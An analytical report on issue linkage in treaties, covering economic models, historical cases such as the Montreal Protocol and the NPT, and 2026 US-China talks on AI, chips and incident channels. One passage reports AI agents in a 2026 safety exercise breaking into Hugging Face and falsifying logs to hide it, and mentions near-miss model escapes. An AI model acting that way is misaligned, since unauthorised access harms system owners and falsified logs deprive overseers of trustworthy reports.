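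Linking a climate treaty to a research-sharing agreement can increase the number of countries that cut emissions, but it may reduce the number that share research, because some will give up the shared research to avoid the cuts. Suppose that, of ten countries, three join the climate treaty and all ten share research when the agreements are separate. When the agreements are linked, seven join, and those seven both cut emissions and share research.

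A country votes for linkage only if the worst result it could get with linkage is better than the best it could get without. Suppose its best option without linkage is to share research and stay out of the climate treaty, which is worth 5 from research and 6 from other countries' emission cuts, or 11. Signing the linked agreement is worth 4 from research and 9 from the climate, or 13. The country votes for linkage because it gains 3 on the climate and loses only 1 on research. If the climate benefit were 6.5 instead of 9, signing would be worth 10.5 and the country would vote against linkage.

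The extra cost of negotiating two issues together makes linkage even less attractive. Carraro and Marchiori find that linkage becomes easier to adopt under majority voting, or when members can withhold more of the research benefits from outsiders.

Members must also be willing to exclude countries that refuse to cut emissions. This is easy if the research club becomes less valuable as it grows, for instance because more companies compete to sell the same invention. It is harder if each new member brings useful scientists, because excluding a country then hurts the members too. Carraro and Marchiori assume that the club's value to each member rises with its size up to a point and then falls, which makes members of a large club more willing to exclude countries.

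Linking more issues is not always better, even without free-riding. Carraro and Marchiori cite work by Alesina and colleagues, who found a trade-off between how many subjects an agreement covers and how many countries will join it. An agreement on many subjects may attract only a few members, which reduces what each gains from the others.

### Tying trade to other standards

Economists have studied linkage most closely where governments tie trade to environmental or labour standards. The models Conconi reviews do not support a general rule for or against linking them.

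In a 2005 model by Nuno Limão, two countries that suffer from each other's pollution always do better overall if they link their trade and environmental agreements, so that they can punish a breach of one under the other. But if trade and environmental policy do not affect each other, the link strengthens cooperation on one only by weakening it on the other. Cooperation on both improves only if cross-border pollution is a serious problem and governments pay little attention to industries that compete with imports.

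Spagnolo's analysis would also predict that linkage helps in that case, even though Limão describes tariffs and pollution taxes as complements. A higher tariff lets a protected industry grow and pollute more, which makes a pollution tax more useful. A government that breaks the trade agreement by raising its tariff therefore has less to gain from breaking the environmental agreement by cutting its pollution tax. This makes the two ways of cheating substitutes, which is the relationship that matters in Spagnolo's analysis.

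Whether linkage helps also depends on where the harm falls. Josh Ederington studied pollution that stays inside the country that produces it, so that countries harm one another only through trade. In that case, linking trade and pollution brings no benefit if the punishment for cheating is a permanent end to cooperation.

The order of negotiations can determine who wants linkage. In Brian Copeland's analysis of talks on trade and global pollution, countries that export goods that are highly polluting to produce prefer to settle free trade first. Free trade commits them to producing more of these goods, which strengthens their position in the later pollution talks. Countries that import the goods prefer to negotiate both issues together.

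A bargain that helps its members can hurt outsiders. In a later model by Limão, a large country offers a small one lower tariffs in exchange for better labour or environmental standards. This gives the large country a reason to raise its tariffs on everyone else, because higher tariffs make the small country's special access more valuable and let the large country ask for more in return.

Conconi and Carlo Perroni studied a strict rule under which countries must cooperate on both trade and the environment or on neither. The rule tends to help when the environmental stakes are small compared with the gains from trade and every country would rather have a partial environmental treaty than none. Countries outside the treaty could otherwise free-ride, but the threat of losing cooperation on trade brings them in. The rule can do harm when environmental compliance is expensive and outsiders gain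 little from a partial treaty. A country may then prefer to cooperate on neither, and the others lose its cooperation on trade as well.

These results are theoretical. In practice, trade agreements often link issues because large companies that operate abroad want governments to protect their patents and investments. Rules on these subjects are usually enforceable, while rules on labour and the environment usually are not. Conconi reports no systematic evidence on how much of this difference comes from lobbying. But an environmental chapter that nobody can enforce is weak evidence that governments exchanged anything for a long-term goal.

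### The costs of a larger package

Linkage gives more people a chance to block an agreement. A health ministry could approve laboratory rules with little opposition, but if the government adds market access for foreign medicines, it also has to satisfy the trade ministry, domestic drug companies and the legislators who represent them. In the first example, opening the market left A worse off by only 1 overall, but that could be made up of a loss of 4 for its drug companies and a gain of 3 for its patients. The companies have the stronger reason to organise, and they may defeat a package that would benefit the country.

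Larger packages also take longer to negotiate. Conconi cites this longer bargaining as one explanation for why governments link issues fairly seldom, and do so more often in regional agreements than in global ones. The delay is especially harmful when one issue is urgent, because governments may have to postpone measures they already agree on until they settle the rest. Sebenius adds that negotiators need more information and may overlook ways the issues affect each other.

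Linkage increases the punishment for cheating but does not make cheating easier to detect. Under the linked agreements in the enforcement example, a state that cheats only on X gains 4 but loses 6 if inspectors notice. If they notice only half the time, its expected loss is 3, so it will cheat. Linkage can also make mistakes more harmful, since a false accusation about X could end cooperation on Y as well. Governments therefore need better verification for linked agreements than for separate ones, on every issue in the package.

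Unrelated disputes can spread in the same way. Suppose each of five agreements has a 5 per cent chance of breaking down in any year, independently of the others. If the failure of one ends them all, the chance of losing all five is about 23 per cent a year. Governments can reduce this risk by suspending only part of their cooperation on the other issues after a breach, but this also weakens the deterrent against breaches.

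## Where issue linkage has worked and where it has failed

Governments publish the treaties they sign, but offers made in failed talks may survive only in old diplomatic papers, if at all. Anyone who studies linkage through signed treaties will therefore see mostly successes. The political scientists Paul Poast and Christina Davis have instead compared many negotiations with different outcomes.

### Trade offers in alliance talks

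Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, studied European military alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, using a database of signed alliances and his own records of negotiations that failed. He used matching to compare negotiations that included an offer of trade cooperation with otherwise similar ones that did not. Trade offers substantially increased the chance of an alliance. His doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, puts the increase at 36 percentage points.

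Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, explains why the effect of issue linkage is hard to measure. Five governments negotiating one alliance form ten pairs, so a researcher who counts each pair separately records one success as ten. Poast instead treated each group of governments as a single case.

Some offers are also missing from the records. Suppose governments made 40 trade offers and 20 of them led to alliances, a success rate of 50 per cent. If 10 of the failed offers went unrecorded, the rate would appear to be 67 per cent. Those 10 would also be counted as failed talks without offers, which would make linkage look even more effective. Poast tried to account for missing offers, but any correction depends on assumptions about what governments said in private.

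Governments that offered trade may also have wanted the alliance more. Suppose eager governments reach agreement 80 per cent of the time and lukewarm ones 40 per cent, whatever they offer on trade. If eager governments conduct nine in ten of the talks with trade offers and one in ten of the talks without them, 76 per cent of the first group will succeed and 44 per cent of the second. Trade offers would then appear to raise the success rate by 32 percentage points even though they had no effect. Matching removes this bias only if researchers can measure eagerness or a close proxy for it. But the imbalance in this example is extreme, and a milder one would explain only part of Poast's result.

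Trade offers have not helped alliance talks in every period. Poast found that they had no positive effect between 1815 and 1859. One possible reason is that European trade treaties became much more common after Britain and France signed one in 1860, so earlier governments had less to offer.

In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013), Poast also tested whether linkage helps states keep their promises, using the case of buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are fighting or have recently fought. Defending such states is dangerous, so their allies have good reason to abandon them. According to the dissertation, buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than those in other alliances, and their allies took advantage of them less often. Trade may have made the allies more loyal, but allies already strongly interested in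 a buffer state may also have been more willing to sign a trade provision.

The dissertation concludes that linkage should be useful in nearly any context, but the evidence does not support so broad a claim. States discussing an alliance usually share an enemy, whereas a treaty on a global risk often needs the consent of rivals.

In a later book, Poast explained the success of alliance talks mainly by whether states had compatible war plans and whether they had attractive alternatives to the alliance. In a discussion of the book in *Roundtable XII-7* (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues, 2021), Kim suggests that economic payments fit this theory best in talks where war plans differ but not every state has a good alternative. If every state has one, a trade concession is less likely to be enough. He also warns that the end of colonial empires may have changed how trade affects alliances, so results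 from before 1945 may not hold today.

### Farm trade

Farm subsidies and import barriers are a good test of linkage because farmers are well organised and governments rarely want to confront them. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) examines American negotiations with Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999. It finds that governments were more likely to open their farm markets when an institution tied farm trade to trade in industrial goods.

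Linkage worked partly by bringing other domestic groups into the argument. In talks on farm trade alone, farmers have a lot to lose and manufacturers have little reason to take part. If the deal also opens foreign markets to cars and machinery, manufacturers will lose sales if farmers block it, so they have a reason to lobby against farm protection. *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001) also examines a different method, in which a government challenges a farm policy as a breach of trade law. In 1988, for example, Japan accepted a ruling against ten of its farm import quotas and removed most of them. Governments can therefore sometimes get results by narrowing a dispute instead of adding issues to it.

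Two rounds of world trade talks show the difference a strong link between issues can make. According to Schoppa's *Agricultural Trade*, a review of Davis's book, governments in the Tokyo Round of the 1970s made great progress on manufactured goods but treated agriculture as a side issue. Europe refused to change its farm policy, and Japan kept many of its quotas. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, each government had to accept the results as a single package. Talks broke down in December 1990 because Latin American countries would not settle other subjects without progress on agriculture. In 1992 the European Community agreed to cut its guaranteed price for cereals by almost 30 per cent and to compensate farmers directly. The round ended successfully the following year, and Japan agreed to import some rice.

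Linkage probably affected how soon and how far Europe changed its policy, but Europe also had domestic reasons for reform. It had become a large grain exporter since the Tokyo Round, and buying and storing unwanted food was expensive.

The same rule, that governments had to accept everything together, failed in the next round, which began in Doha in 2001. Talks collapsed in 2008 after the United States and India, among others, disagreed about how far poor countries could raise tariffs to protect farmers from a surge of imports. Governments later made progress by settling some issues separately, agreeing on simpler customs procedures in 2013 and on ending farm export subsidies in 2015.

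### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, the ozone-damaging chemicals then used in refrigerators and aerosols. The United States had already restricted CFCs in aerosols, and its chemical companies wanted any further limits to apply to foreign competitors too. China and India used few CFCs at the time, but they wanted affordable refrigerators for their growing populations, and their planned growth could have offset much of what richer countries cut.

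Under the original treaty, developed countries had to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years. Members also agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later to stop importing products that contained them.

China and India stayed out despite the extra time. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay developing countries' additional costs. It began with $160 million for three years, and members promised $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and countries have now phased out almost all the CFCs they once used.

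China and India asked for money and joined after they got it, which is good evidence that the fund mattered to them. Mexico ratified the treaty in 1988, before the fund existed, so not every developing country needed it. The effect of the trade restrictions is harder to judge because members rarely had to use them, which could mean either that the threat worked or that it was unnecessary. South Korea, which exported electrical goods, did have a strong reason to join before its customers stopped buying products that contained CFCs.

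Linkage explains much less about why the United States wanted the treaty. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. A US government study then estimated that limiting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion up to 2075, and that the benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, would exceed $1 trillion even if the United States acted alone. A government that believed these figures would have wanted to cut CFCs whatever other countries did.

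Industry's position also changed. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had been looking for substitutes and expected to sell them if governments restricted CFCs. In March 1988, after a scientific panel confirmed that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, the company said it would stop making them. Cheaper substitutes reduced the cost of complying for everyone, including the countries that received money, so deeper cuts became easier to accept even without linkage.

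Money also helped members deal with a country that broke its promises. In 1995 Russia said it could not phase out CFCs by the deadline. Other members restricted its CFC exports, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. The aid addressed the cause of the violation, since the Russian government was short of money after the Soviet collapse, and the export limits gave Russia a further reason to accept the arrangement.

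### The nuclear bargain

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany. Many countries without the bomb wanted nuclear power stations, and industrial countries such as West Germany, Italy and Japan feared that inspections would put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage. These countries also objected to a treaty that would restrict them while the existing nuclear powers kept their weapons.

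Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their civilian programmes. In return, all members kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The NPT now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

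It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the exchange. For more than twenty years, countries could often buy nuclear technology without joining the treaty. West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell reactors and enrichment technology to Brazil, which did not join until 1998. In 1992, the main suppliers finally agreed to require inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities before selling it major equipment. They weakened this condition in 2008 by exempting India, which had nuclear weapons and remained outside the treaty.

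Many countries also had other reasons not to build the bomb. The United States promised to defend Japan and West Germany, so they had less need for their own weapons. In the mid-1970s, South Korea tried to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. It cancelled the purchase after the United States threatened to withhold support for its civilian nuclear programme and to reconsider the alliance. That was also issue linkage, but the most valuable benefit at stake was military protection, which the NPT does not provide.

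Peaceful technology can also make the forbidden activity easier. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. This is a problem for AI proposals modelled on the nuclear bargain, because a reward works badly when it gives the recipient the means to break its promise.

The disarmament promise has been the hardest part of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to enforce. It has no deadline and doesn't specify how many weapons must be destroyed. World stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mainly through decisions and agreements by the United States and Russia after their rivalry eased. In 1995 members made the treaty permanent. Countries without nuclear weapons received new promises in return, including work towards a ban on nuclear tests, but they gave up the chance to let the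 treaty expire if the nuclear powers did not disarm.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without agreement, as the previous two had. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted that the final document say Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president decided that there was no consensus and did not ask members to adopt the text.

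Disarmament was another difficulty, besides Iran. Despite their quarrels, the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments on it from the document, according to Flatoff and Kimball. The first draft mentioned a replacement for the expired New START treaty, a halt to making bomb material, and no first use of nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations account, the final draft left out all three, along with the principle that making the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent did not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons forever.

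The United States proposed adopting only the section on improving future reviews. Russia and China opposed this, and China objected to taking one part out of a package. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Iran also blocked agreement on that section and that another dispute might have ended the conference even without the one over Iran. Governments therefore could not adopt even a modest procedural reform once the larger text had failed.

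A failed NPT review conference does not end anyone's obligations under the treaty. Most countries without nuclear weapons still prefer the treaty to a world in which their neighbours are free to build them. This helps the treaty last, but it also gives these countries less leverage over the nuclear powers, since leaving in protest would put their own security at risk.

### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

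The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after ratification by developed countries that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of the developed world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, with about 36 per cent, rejected the treaty in 2001. By 2004 the developed countries that had ratified it accounted for 44 per cent. Russia had another 17 per cent, so it could decide whether the treaty took effect.

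The European Union wanted to save the Kyoto Protocol, and Russia wanted to join the World Trade Organization, which required existing members to accept its terms of entry. In May 2004 the two settled the terms on which the EU would support Russian entry. Russia agreed to raise its low domestic gas prices gradually, and the EU softened some of its demands for changes to the Russian gas industry. President Putin said the EU's flexibility would make Russia more favorable to Kyoto and that his government would move faster towards ratification. Russia ratified the treaty in November, and it took effect in February 2005.

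Russia might have ratified anyway. Its target was to keep emissions between 2008 and 2012 at their 1990 level, and in 2004 they were still about a third lower because so much Soviet industry had closed. Russia could meet the target without doing anything and hoped to sell its spare emission allowances. Some of Putin's advisers opposed the treaty, but delaying ratification also gave Russia time to ask for more. The timing of Putin's statement suggests that the WTO deal helped, but doesn't prove that it was necessary.

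The deal led to almost no additional emissions cuts by Russia itself. Its main effect was to make other countries' targets binding, including those of Japan, Canada and the EU. Even that effect was limited, because the EU had already passed the law for its carbon market, Canada later withdrew from Kyoto, and Russia refused to take on a new target after 2012.

The EU could promise only its own support for Russia's WTO membership. Russia still had to agree terms with other members, including the United States, and did not join until August 2012, almost eight years after ratifying Kyoto. The EU could not revoke Russia's membership later to win deeper emissions cuts, and it had not asked for that power. It had traded its support for a single decision, ratification, which is much easier to secure than years of costly compliance.

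### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement. The Soviet government wanted American loans, technology, and the same tariff rates as most other countries, and it agreed to pay part of its wartime debts. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped trade would make Soviet foreign policy more restrained.

Congress had to approve the lower tariffs, but it wanted freer emigration from the Soviet Union in return. The Soviet Union severely restricted emigration and had just introduced a tax on emigrants with higher education, which mainly affected Jews. Senator Henry Jackson, who was preparing to run for president, and Congressman Charles Vanik proposed denying normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration.

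The threat had some early success. Soviet officials stopped collecting the tax in 1973, and about 35,000 Jews left that year. Kissinger then sought a quiet understanding that would let more people leave. In October 1974 Jackson published letters about the understanding and said he expected at least 60,000 exit visas a year. Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had been trying to avoid any such public commitment, and he privately rejected Jackson's account of what Moscow had promised.

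Congress passed the Jackson-Vanik amendment as part of a trade law, which President Ford signed in January 1975. A separate law limited the U.S. export bank's new loans to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years. Later in January, the Soviet government rejected the 1972 trade agreement. Jewish emigration fell to about 13,000 in 1975.

The linkage made the deal less rewarding for the Soviet Union and more embarrassing to accept. Tariffs mattered less to the Soviet Union than credit because many of its exports were raw materials, on which American tariffs were low. The limit on loans therefore removed much of what it wanted. Accepting would also have meant letting the US Congress publicly judge each year how the Soviet government treated its citizens.

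Emigration had already fallen sharply in 1974, before the Soviet Union rejected the agreement, so the amendment may not explain the whole decline. Emigration rose to about 51,000 in 1979, although the Soviet Union still lacked normal trade terms, then collapsed when relations worsened after the invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet leaders seem to have used emigration as a signal in the wider relationship, which makes the amendment's effect hard to isolate.

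Linkage had more success with some other communist countries. Romania received normal tariffs in 1975 under a waiver that had to be renewed each year, which gave it a reason to let people leave as each renewal approached. It wanted American trade and some independence from Moscow, and it had less prestige at stake than a superpower.

By the 1990s Russians could travel freely and the original reason for the restriction on Russia was gone, but Congress kept it until Russia joined the WTO in 2012, when keeping it would have put American exporters at a disadvantage. Governments may find it easier to add a condition than to remove one, which would make the next negotiation harder.

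### Climate talks and Taiwan

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan. China claims the island and wanted to discourage official American contact with it. Three days later the Chinese government halted eight kinds of cooperation with the United States, cancelling several military meetings and suspending talks on climate change, drug trafficking and other crimes.

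The Biden administration wanted to keep cooperation on climate change separate from other disputes, but China rejected this approach. In September 2021, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the relationship around it was a desert.

China suspended the climate talks too late to stop the visit, and Biden could not have forbidden it, because Congress is independent of the president. China was in effect punishing one branch of government for another's decision. It may also have meant to discourage future visits. In April 2023 Taiwan's president met the next speaker in California instead of Taiwan, perhaps partly because of how China had reacted. But they probably chose California more to avoid further military exercises around the island than to save the climate talks.

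Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks in November 2022. A working group the two countries had planned in 2021 started work only after their joint climate statement in November 2023. Anti-drug cooperation also resumed that month, and the United States removed a Chinese police institute from a list that restricted its access to American goods. China therefore gained a concession by restoring one form of cooperation it had suspended, but it did not get the United States to change its policy on Taiwan.

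The damage to the climate from China's suspension of talks with the United States is difficult to measure. Neither country dropped its national targets, and Congress passed the largest climate law in American history the same month. But earlier cooperation had mattered, since a joint announcement by the two countries in 2014 helped prepare for the Paris Agreement. China may have targeted the talks because suspending them did it little harm compared with restricting trade.

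### What separates the successes from the failures

In the more successful bargains, countries made concessions without giving up what they cared about most. China and India could still expand refrigeration under the Montreal Protocol, and Japan could keep nuclear power and American protection under the NPT. By contrast, better climate cooperation could not compensate China for what it saw as a threat to its claim on Taiwan.

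| Case | What the demand threatened | Who controlled the reward or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Cheap refrigeration, with substitutes getting cheaper | Members controlled the money and their own imports |
| NPT | The option of building a bomb | Supplier states controlled technology, and nuclear powers controlled disarmament |
| Russia and Kyoto | Very little, because Russia already met its target | The EU controlled only its own support for WTO entry |
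| Jackson–Vanik | Soviet control over emigration and prestige | Congress, while the president conducted the talks |
| Climate talks, 2022 | American contact with Taiwan | China controlled the talks, but Biden did not control Pelosi |

Linkage also seems to work better when those offering the reward control it. Members of the Montreal Protocol could pay out the fund's money in stages and stop if a country failed to use it properly. Congress had to approve the trade terms that the Soviet government expected, so Kissinger could not guarantee them, and the Soviet Union faced the risk of involuntary defection by the United States.

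The NPT has been more successful at preventing the spread of nuclear weapons than at disarmament, partly because its members exchanged different kinds of promises. Inspectors can check whether a country is diverting uranium this year, but nobody can say exactly when a government has failed to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. Governments with short time horizons also place little value on a vague benefit at an uncertain date.

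Domestic supporters can help keep the two halves of a bargain linked. In *Organizing for Issue Linkage*, Lee argues that linkage broadens support for freer trade when the groups it affects can enforce it. An environmental group has little reason to support a trade deal with an environmental chapter if it cannot monitor the other country's compliance or organise a response to violations. Lee argues that international organisations can help with both. Manufacturers in the Uruguay Round did not need anyone else to investigate for them because they could see that their gains depended on a farm agreement.

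These conditions are only suggestive, because the Montreal Protocol had money, trade restrictions, convincing science and improving substitutes all at once, and we cannot tell from its success which of them were necessary. Linkage also appears to be better at getting countries to join an agreement than at getting them to make large changes. Russia's ratification brought Kyoto into force without requiring Russian cuts, and the deepest cuts in CFC use came when complying was becoming cheaper.

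Famous cases are also a biased sample. Historians and negotiators remember a treaty that nearly every country joined, or a public breakdown between superpowers, more often than an offer that officials quietly dropped. Suppose governments try linkage 100 times and succeed 40 times. If historians write about 90 per cent of the successes and 30 per cent of the failures, readers will find 36 successes and 18 failures, and may conclude that linkage works two-thirds of the time.

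Economic negotiations often fail, even though both sides expect to benefit. In *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?*, Konken and Lee (2020) collected data on negotiations that the United States and Canada had begun. A third of the investment treaty negotiations failed, as did half of those on preferential trade agreements. These figures cover all such talks and do not measure linkage, but they show how much a researcher could miss by studying only signed agreements.

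Governments also choose when to try linkage. They may use it on their hardest problems, which would make it look less effective than it is, or save it for talks that are already close to success, which would make it look more effective than it is. A fairer test would compare similar negotiations with and without a linkage offer, including those that ended before anyone drafted a treaty. Poast made this comparison for alliance negotiations, but the cases involving ozone, nuclear weapons and climate change are too few and too different to compare in the same way.

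## Linking AI safety to trade, chips and access to AI

The United States controls access to the best American-designed chips, which Chinese AI companies want, and China refines most of the rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both governments also say they want to keep AI under human control. Their presidents met three times in 2026, which gives some evidence of whether the two countries would trade one kind of concession for another.

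### The 2026 meetings

The meetings took place during a trade-war truce that Trump and Xi had agreed to in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The truce was due to last a year and included a suspension of rare-earth export controls, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*.

The published results of the May meeting in Beijing concerned commerce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists Chinese promises to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year, and to address shortages of rare earths. The two governments also created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The White House document does not mention AI or chips. China's commerce ministry announced that both sides would cut some tariffs, but the American document omits this (Fortune, 2026).

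In Washington in September, the US and Chinese presidents agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. American fish, wood and medical devices would benefit, as would Chinese toys and small appliances, according to Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026). The United States imported about $440 billion of Chinese goods in 2024, so the deal covers roughly 7 per cent of those imports. The presidents also extended the tariff truce to 10 January 2027.

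This time, the meeting's published results included AI. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries would use the dialogue to prevent misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

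On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the next talks to cover how to test advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

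| Meeting | Trade | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Purchases of aircraft and farm goods, and two new boards | Absent from the American fact sheet |
| Washington, September | Better tariff terms for $30 billion of goods each way, and a longer truce | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | No tariff changes | An understanding on military AI, according to American officials |

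China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call to coordinate on AI safety and a plan to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship, but does not mention chips, the truce or military AI. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI the same day but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reports no tariff changes from the talks. As of late November, the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

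### Was AI part of the trade deal?

None of the published terms makes the AI dialogue depend on tariffs, or tariffs on AI.

The two governments also seem to have kept the subjects apart in practice. In November China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026, but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Its rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Trump announced the joint guardrails anyway. China objected to the chip rule, but three days after the rule came out Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

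The trade deal's design left out the goods that matter most to AI. *The Missing Deliverable* (Evenett, 2026) records that American officials described the goods eligible for tariff cuts as "non-sensitive", "non-critical" and "non-strategic", and that Bessent's examples included fireworks. Advanced AI chips are sensitive, critical and strategic, so the Board of Trade could not include them in a bargain without changing its purpose.

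There may still have been an informal connection. Trump reportedly put off tougher chip limits before his trip. Asked about the disagreement within his administration, he said he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a summary of other outlets' reports compiled partly by software. If the account is right, the visit briefly affected the timing of American chip policy.

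The AI talks also depend on broader relations between the United States and China. Xi warned Trump in Shenzhen to avoid "major disruptions" over Taiwan. China suspended climate talks after Pelosi visited the island in 2022, although no agreement had tied those talks to Taiwan, and it could do the same to the AI dialogue. Linkage could harm AI safety in this way, and neither government has yet used it to promote AI safety.

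### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the most specific AI measure both governments have announced, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes it as an agreement in principle to explore a way of sharing information. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what they would do after an alert.

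Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, because otherwise officials might have nothing to pass on. The governments would then need a shared threshold for alerting each other, and technical staff to judge whether an incident met it.

The choice of threshold determines which incidents a country must report. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Triolo expects unauthorised access to computers in either country to be a likely trigger for reporting. If so, the United States would have to report a similar break-in at a Chinese company. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical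 or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, the United States would not have to report the break-in.

A government has a good reason to report an accident that another country might mistake for an attack, because silence could lead to retaliation. It has much less reason to report that a model nearly escaped from a domestic laboratory, since the report would embarrass the company and might reveal what its models can do. Yet these near misses could be the most useful warnings of a loss of control.

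A government may also decline to respond through an existing communication channel. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

The military understanding is even vaguer. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. The 2026 understanding covers more kinds of military action, but so far only American officials have described it. Nobody has defined a "major" operation, and an outsider could not easily tell whether an officer had considered an AI system's recommendation or simply approved it.

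Both governments could keep all these promises while changing very little. A working alert system could still prevent a dangerous mistake, and it would require little from either government. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He points out that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

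### Easing chip controls in return for safety

The United States could license the sale of better chips to China in return for safety commitments. China would make its developers test their models for dangerous abilities, report incidents and admit inspectors to the data centres that used the chips. Chinese companies would gain computing power, American chip companies would gain sales, and American officials would learn more about Chinese models.

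The offer would have some support in Washington. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. A foreign concession might help one side of an argument already under way inside the government, as it did at the Bonn summit in 1978.

The United States has traded away export restrictions on chip technology before, but not for safety commitments. In July 2025 it lifted limits on exports of chip-design software after China agreed to resume shipments of rare earths. That December Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The United States cannot offer these concessions again in exchange for safety commitments unless it first withdraws them.

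The chips the US still offers China may also be losing their value as an inducement. The H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few because they are trying to build their own. He thinks China's chips are many years behind. If he is right, newer American chips would still be a strong inducement, but Trump says he wants to sell China only older ones.

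Advanced chips could also strengthen a rival, because they can be used to train military as well as commercial systems and would help Chinese developers catch up with American companies. Like the reactor that Canada supplied to India, chips supplied as a reward could give the recipient the means to break the agreement.

Renting out computing power would carry less of this risk than selling chips. Suppose China loses 2 units of value a year by keeping its safety commitments. If the United States delivers chips worth 10, China can drop the commitments afterwards and keep the chips. If the United States instead rents China computing power worth 3 a year, and would end the rental if China broke its commitments, China would lose more by breaking them than by keeping them. The arrangement would fail once better Chinese chips reduced the value of the rented power below 2. The November rule restricted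 this rented access, the kind the United States could most easily withdraw if China broke its word.

To check compliance, inspectors would need to know where the chips were and what they were doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two ways to locate chips:

- Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. Governments could start this immediately, but they would have to admit foreigners.
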